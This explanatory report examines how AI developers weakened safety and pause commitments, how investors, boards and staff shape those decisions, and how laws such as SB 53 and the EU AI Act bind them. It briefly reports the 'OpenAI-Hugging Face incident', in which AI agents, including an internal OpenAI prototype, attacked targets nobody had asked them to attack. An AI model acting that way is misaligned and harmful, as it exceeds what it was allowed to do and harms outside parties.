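In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard, but called the wording "ambiguous" and said it meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler did not find the wording ambiguous.

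The same month, Google released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations also applied to Deep Think, then said Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that users had already been using that model without knowing it.

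The third company, xAI, had set an unusually clear limit by promising not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

These are a critic's interpretations, and each company had an explanation. But each company wrote its own rule and decided what it meant, and no outside body could settle the question before release. xAI had this problem even though its rule included a clear number, because it could still decide which models the number covered.

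### Should a careful developer stop alone?

Anthropic's leaders gave two reasons for giving up the pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in, but he worried that a company has a reason to misread its own tests when it applies a strict rule that would hurt it.

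Developers often add that if one developer pauses alone, someone less careful will take the lead. Suppose a careful developer's best model would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, a careless developer's would carry 6%, and the world faces the risk from whichever developer leads. If they are equally likely to lead, the average risk is 4%. If the careful developer drops out, the risk rises to 6%.

This argument assumes that the careless developer would behave the same way without competition. Suppose instead that it cuts corners because it is being chased, and that alone it would take more time and its risk would be 3%. The careful developer would then reduce the risk from 4% to 3% by dropping out. The answer therefore depends on how much a careful developer speeds up its rivals by staying in the race.

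Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead lets Anthropic pull other companies toward better practices, but "also accelerates the field". He calls the pull a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to explain why to the companies they turned down, and those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Japanese firms faced similar pressure, because managers expected a firm known for cutting jobs to have trouble hiring.

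Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is leading its rivals into two races, one toward better safety and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. He also notes that a company can set an example without being first, as Amodei admits. Neither Mowshowitz nor Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, although the case for staying in the race depends on it.

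Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the developers for the race. He says they spent years stalling broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's pause failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because it demanded the wrong things. If so, a better-written policy that applied only to Anthropic would have failed too.

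In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They expected investors and suppliers of computing power to refuse to fund a company whose safety promises hurt its returns. Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which fits the prediction, but Kaplan and Karnofsky blamed rivals and the difficulty of honest testing, not investors. The rest of Anthropic's framework remains in place, so the prediction was only partly right.

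The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for July 2026 found the same retreat at other companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Anthropic still ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The institute and several reviewers have long argued that advanced AI is very dangerous, which may have lowered the grades. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. The finding about pausing is easier to trust than the grades, because anyone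 can compare the old policies with the new ones.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI warned in new papers that AI was advancing faster than regulation could follow. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within the same two weeks both companies released their most powerful models yet, offered free tools to attract developers and filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in a June essay for compulsory testing by outside experts and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. A company that asks for a law while continuing to release models may sincerely prefer a rule that binds everyone, but it gives up little by asking until the law passes.

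In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

The calls became more concrete on September 12, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using AI to build the next generation. His second was that, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

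His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first part.

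*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the main rivals endorsed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them set a speed. The endorsements suggest that AI developers may resemble Macy and Evtushenko's stuck group, in which everyone is waiting for a first mover, although it is easy to endorse a slowdown that has no terms.

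Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for rules that favored them. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's proposals would concentrate power with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that the company asking everyone to slow down was currently winning. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader, which gives outsiders a reason to distrust Amodei's proposal but doesn't show that his warning is wrong.

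Amodei also set a limit on the slowdown, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed by more than their lead over China. This is the argument against one company pausing alone, applied to countries. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way of a joint effort.

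Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges alarmed some start-ups that build on the two companies' models. This is compatible with the rise in downloads after Anthropic refused the Defense Department, because a member of the public can support a company's refusal without losing anything, while a slowdown directly hurts a start-up that depends on better models.

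### A limit that everyone could measure

Any agreed limit needs a measure that all companies can apply. On November 23 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A cap on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

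A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the company's formal proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits together and show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal resembles the old if-then commitments, except that it would bind every developer that agreed and no company would have to stop alone.

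However, perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can make it much better at tasks such as programming without improving those predictions. A limit on perplexity could therefore push developers toward more reinforcement learning. They would then stay within the limit while their models became more capable, much as a Japanese firm could keep its promise to regular employees while filling vacancies with people on fixed-term contracts.

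### What developers actually held back

Anthropic offers the clearest example of a delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. The delay was not a response to a security incident, and he was willing to extend it. He called six weeks "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

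Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. If it trained such a model every 12 weeks, the wait would take up a sixth of the cycle. Amodei describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Lotz reports that he also lists pausing model launches among the company's voluntary safety practices.

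Anthropic's six-week delay goes further than its October share filing had suggested to Mowshowitz, who read the filing to mean that the company would not slow down alone. But the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it fell behind. The February policy allows delay while the company has a significant lead, and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning in September. Amodei still makes one promise that doesn't depend on rivals, which is that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely.

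Google formally kept a different kind of limit for almost seven years. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, it announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021 suggested that the company was moving back toward security work, and how it dismissed employees who protested. Employee pressure had won the pledge but was not enough to stop Google from removing it in early 2025, when the company cited competition and geopolitics.

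Restraint costs a company less when it can keep selling its products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. Pausing the release instead would have left the market to a less-restrained competitor.

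## Can investors push AI developers off their commitments?

Ordinary shareholders can't vote out the board of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI. In the earlier two-firm example, a manager gave up a costly limit because impatient owners might dismiss anyone who kept it. At these companies, the risk of such a dismissal is close to zero. But investors can still sell their shares, charge more for new funding or attach conditions to it, and many employees own enough stock to care about its price. The two clearest cases of investor influence come from OpenAI, and neither was about whether to release a model.

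### Anthropic's seven board seats

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the public could buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock can't dilute this share, and that it lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. Without the Class F share, the founders would have little control. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

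The Long-Term Benefit Trust also holds a single special share, which has no financial value and lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Their majority depends on a seat they don't fully control. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and that shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

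In a dispute, the trust and the founders can each count on replacing three directors, and neither can install a majority without the other's agreement. Public investors have no seat of their own. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Going public therefore reduced investors' formal power over the board.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to be the trust's choices. But the board does not normally decide whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company has assessed the risks well enough. The exception, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s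 IPO filing raises a costly question*, is that both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on low marginal risk.

Anthropic also told investors that its assessments may lead it to delay a model's release, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, so buyers have little basis to complain later that they were not warned. Anthropic did not say how long it would accept lower revenue, or who would prevail if the chief executive, the board and the trust disagreed.

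### Changing the rules, or suing over them

Investors might once have been able to override the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders couldn't assess this failsafe without knowing the size of the required majority, and suggested that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to help reach it.

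The current rules make that harder. Dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). One founder could therefore block dissolution even if every investor wanted it. Amazon and Google now hold Class N stock, which normally has no votes. Founders and employees acting together are a bigger threat to the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that they could neutralize the trustees in a dispute over, for example, delaying a very advanced model by a few months for extra tests. Mowshowitz also concludes that founders and employees can overrule the trust.

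When the founders' special share eventually lapses, the board will split into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile investor would then need several annual elections to replace all the shareholder-elected directors, and the trust would keep its own seats. Companies once widely used staggered boards to discourage takeovers, though most large American companies have abandoned them this century.

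Suing is more realistic for an outside shareholder than voting, but how realistic depends on which promise the company has broken. Sharma notes that to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and voting stock made up half of that value, the group would need shares worth $50 billion.

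A lawsuit over the public purpose is much cheaper to bring. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with that purpose if they own 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Shareholders could sue because they thought Anthropic was too cautious or too reckless, but they would probably lose either way. People who own no shares can't sue under this rule. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that being a public benefit corporation does not by itself make directors accountable to the public, and gives this as a reason for creating the trust.

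The legal form still matters in a takeover. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's 2022 offer, which was far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, because refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests, and so could have refused to break an implicit contract for money. Japanese managers had that choice because their shareholders were friendly.

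### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

| Developer | Who controls the election of directors | Legal duty to balance profit with a public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders | Yes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity | Yes |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes in its parent, Alphabet | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | No |
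| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | No |

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, while Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them without Microsoft's agreement. Delaware's attorney general let the reorganization proceed on the condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A foundation committee can also halt the release of a model.

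On paper this is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's, since it takes investors' interests out of safety decisions instead of having directors balance them. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, and a foundation can hardly act as an independent check on a company if they share directors.

The founders of Google and Meta own shares with ten votes each, which gives them control even though they own a much smaller share of the equity. Such arrangements are now common, with 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 having more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Neither Google nor Meta has a body like the trust that could overrule the founders on safety.

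Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it gave up that status in 2024, about a year later. It joined SpaceX in early 2026, and SpaceX went public that June. Shareholders who disagree with how Musk weighs safety against speed at xAI can sell their shares, but they have little hope of changing his approach by voting.

### Pressure without a vote

In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but it could halve the total if OpenAI had not reorganized by the end of the year. The old structure capped what investors could earn and sent any further profit to OpenAI's charity. OpenAI reorganized in October and removed the cap. SoftBank was probably not the only reason, since OpenAI had wanted a simpler structure for some time. But SoftBank was able to put financial pressure on OpenAI to change a safeguard without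 having the power to replace its directors.

Any company that expects to need more money is open to this kind of pressure, and Anthropic expects to spend a great deal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended filing that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz had estimated $800 billion a week earlier. In the third quarter, Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion renting computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

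Against this, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a separate private placement. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before that. The total would be about $238 billion if the company had spent little of it in the meantime.

Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay, to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic would easily pass this test. Its revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so $238 billion would cover more than three years of costs at that rate with no revenue. A 90-day delay to one model would leave most revenue in place.

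A permanent slowdown would be much harder. The same $238 billion covers little more than a quarter of Anthropic's commitments, which leaves about $657 billion to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders over the next two decades. Anthropic can therefore afford to pause but not to stop growing, and the longer a pause lasts, the more it resembles an end to growth.

A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise the missing money. The market valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November. Raising another $100 billion would give the new investors about 5.4% of the company at the higher value and 9.1% at $1 trillion. Managers can notice that difference without any shareholder threatening them. Foreign funds seem to have influenced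 Japanese firms in the same way.

Nolan does not link the fall in Anthropic's shares to any safety decision. Better evidence comes from September, when shares in AI-related companies fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, attributes the fall to worries that a slowdown would hurt companies across the sector. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought investors need not worry, because the companies weren't saying they would cancel their listings, stop buying computing power or stop training models. If he was right, investors tolerate talk of restraint partly because they don't expect companies to hold back much.

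An AI developer with strong profits from other businesses can still need outside money. Meta earns huge sums from advertising, yet KSL carried a report in October that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion.

### Suppliers as shareholders

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners". Such stakes resemble Japanese cross-shareholding but do not protect managers in the same way.

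Amazon and Google can't vote their shares in support of management, as Japan's friendly banks could. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares become ordinary voting stock, but this is harmless as long as the founders keep their 50.1%. Anthropic's defense against takeovers therefore doesn't depend on its partners' loyalty, and the partners' influence comes from what they sell and lend to the company.

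A supplier that owns part of its customer gains when the customer does well, but it also gains when the customer buys more than it needs. Suppose a cloud company owns 12% of an AI developer and earns 30 cents of profit on each dollar the developer spends on its services. If the developer wastes $10 billion on unnecessary computing power, the cloud company's stake loses $1.2 billion in value, but its cloud business earns $3 billion. The supplier gains overall whenever its profit margin is larger than its stake. Japan's main banks also had a reason to lend their clients more than they needed, but they mainly wanted their loans repaid, while a cloud company's sales grow fastest when its customer expands quickly.

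Some deals also tie funding to performance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private company shares, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it payable only when Anthropic reaches milestones. If a pause made Anthropic miss such a target, the company would lose funding as well as sales.

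The notes from Broadcom, a chip company, finance Anthropic's chip rent, and their interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. This relieves the pressure at first, but at 9% a year, an unpaid debt would double in about eight years.

The chipmaker AMD has tied ownership to growth even more directly. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD's shares, in stages, as OpenAI installs more AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. This is one of the few cases in which an AI developer may own part of its supplier, as Japanese companies often did.

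Japanese groups preferred to trade among themselves, while the suppliers of AI developers sell to almost everyone. Amazon agreed in November 2025 to sell OpenAI $38 billion of cloud services. In the same month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia promised up to $10 billion. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, the owner of xAI, though PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) notes that either side can end that deal in 90 days. Unlike Japan's stable shareholders, who stood by one company through hard times, these investors back several developers and can do well whichever one wins.

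Owning part of a rival could also weaken the race, because a firm that undercuts the rival damages its own investment. In the two-firm example, restraint was sustainable if a firm's discount factor was at least 0.5. Suppose one firm also receives a tenth of the other's profit, and that a firm earns 1 in the year its rival undercuts it. For the firm with the stake, mutual restraint is now worth 6.6 a year, undercutting brings 10.1 once, and each later year without restraint is worth 2.2. The threshold falls to 3.5/7.9, or about 0.44. Google, which develops Gemini models, owns part of Anthropic. But the effect is small, and it works only if Google's managers weigh the investment when they decide how fast to develop Gemini.

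These stakes have let Anthropic be somewhat more patient, since long contracts and loans let it plan years ahead. But they have mostly sped it up, because the money pays for computing power and some of it depends on growth. None of the terms that Rijo and Augment describe pay Anthropic to wait.

### What going public changed

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Listed companies report results every quarter, so a delay that runs past the end of a quarter will show up in those results. Tallarita told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company.

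Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, goes further and argues that a listed Anthropic will answer to its shareholders above all. But the directors of a public benefit corporation must legally weigh other interests too, and outside shareholders can't remove Anthropic's directors. Law professor Ann Lipton, whom Tangermann quotes from an interview with The Verge, raises the better objection that the founders and the trust hold the real power, so the public must rely on them to balance society's interests properly. The lack of anyone who can correct the founders may be a bigger problem than investors.

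Going public has already made that power easier to examine. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the terms of the trust agreement as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic had to publish the agreement with its prospectus, and outsiders learned of the 10% threshold for enforcing it.

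The rules for listed companies also led Anthropic to disclose information about risk. In November it told investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". AI speeding up its own development is one of the dangers the policy is meant to catch. A private company could have kept that forecast to itself, at least until it reached the threshold.

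People who buy shares can sue over false statements in the prospectus, so a safety claim made there carries a legal risk that the same claim in a blog post may not. This gives a company reason to be truthful, but also to be vague. Anthropic warned that there was "no assurance" its safeguards would prove adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Shareholders can usually recover only money lost on their shares, so these lawsuits do not compensate people who were harmed by an unsafe model but never bought shares.

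Amodei argued on the day of the listing that it left Anthropic financially stronger and so more able to do the right thing. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The cash supports his argument for pauses lasting months. But it does not resolve Sharma's question of who could insist on a delay if Amodei himself came to oppose it.

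In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called an immediate stock market listing "ill-advised" and put it off until at least 2027. By waiting, OpenAI avoids being judged by the stock market every quarter, but it still has to satisfy private investors, and the public learns less about its finances and internal rules.

### Staff with shares

The employees who could punish a developer for breaking a safety promise are now also some of its largest investors. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its stock, an average of about $44 million each, though long-serving staff probably hold far more than recent recruits. A delay that took 5% off the share price would cost the average employee about $2.2 million on paper. Unlike Japanese workers defending their jobs, these employees may lose money by defending a pause.

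Wealth could make some employees more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign on principle. Kreps instead expects the money to raise "the temperature and egos" inside the company. No one has measured which effect is stronger.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has put about 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit. These steps reduce what the founders personally gain from a high share price, but a donor who wants to fund as much good work as possible still wants the price to rise.

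Some staff have already protested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei published his call for a slowdown in the same week. Given the timing, pressure from staff may have contributed, but Amodei gave other reasons.

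Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Many of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and some prominent members now oppose the company. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its founding vision.

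Five anonymous accounts can't show how most of the staff feel, and people who have left may be more critical than those who stayed. But the loss of outside allies could affect hiring. Amodei has described recruits' interest in safety as one of the main ways Anthropic influences its rivals. If the most safety-minded researchers no longer want to work there, the company will lose some of the people most likely to object when it weakens a promise.

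### Have investors changed a safety decision?

Neither the coverage of Anthropic's listing nor the accounts of its filings describe an investor making a developer release a model early or drop a safeguard. Such influence may leave no record, because a manager who expects investors to react badly to a delay can choose never to propose one. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for barely two weeks, too short a time to test how it behaves under stock market pressure.

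The nearest case is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The board that dismissed him answered to no shareholder. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed. The company was then preparing to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm reviewed the episode and concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development.

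This was not a safety decision, but it showed that an investor without a vote could help defeat a board with full legal control if the staff sided with the investor. The same could happen to a board that stopped a release, because employees would have to choose between the directors and an alternative that kept their shares valuable. In 2023 nearly all the staff chose the alternative, though many may simply have thought the board was wrong.

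Some AI developers have retreated from their commitments without investors forcing them to. Google dropped its weapons pledge, and Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their commitments to pause. Throughout, the founders of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, held more than half of the votes in their companies.

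## What outside backing do AI safety commitments have?

US state law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and follow them, but lets each company decide what its policy promises. EU law also requires them to reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, provides for outside auditors but has no penalties. None of these requires a company to restore the pause commitments that several have weakened since 2024.

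### Four instruments

| Instrument | Main duties | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; smaller ones have lighter duties | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
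| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Similar large developers | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Anyone offering a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU, normally one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
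| White House Accord | Internal safety team, controls, outside auditor, board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | None |

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and protects model weights. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Excluding them would have left a serious gap, because one of the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 was an internal research prototype, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

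Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so people harmed by a company that ignored its framework must rely on other laws. A class action over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud statute, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and removed the ban.

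The EU publishes a code of practice that shows developers how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning. But the company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

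The White House Accord began with one of the companies it covers. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The one-page text had no timeline until December 3, when the White House published dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

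- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they will judge controls against standards that the companies write. A financial auditor is paid by its client too, but it checks the accounts against rules that the client did not choose.

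In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. They add that the companies were already doing some of what it asks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

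The accord's text says Congress might later turn the accord's steps into law. According to the accounting firm EY, a bipartisan House draft from 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require outside audits and protect whistleblowers. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### Enforcing a policy or setting one

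Suppose two developers each have a model that may have crossed a danger threshold. The first has promised to pause until its safeguards are ready, while the second has promised to "take appropriate measures". Both release their models without further safeguards. If the law only enforces published policies, the first has clearly broken it and the second probably hasn't, though the public faces the same danger from both.

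A careful company might therefore avoid making a strict promise. If it thinks there is a one in five chance each year that it will want to break the promise, and that the resulting lawsuit and bad publicity would cost $200 million, the promise costs it an average of $40 million a year, compared with almost nothing for a vague promise.

The $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The largest EU fine would be about eleven days of revenue, or $2 billion.

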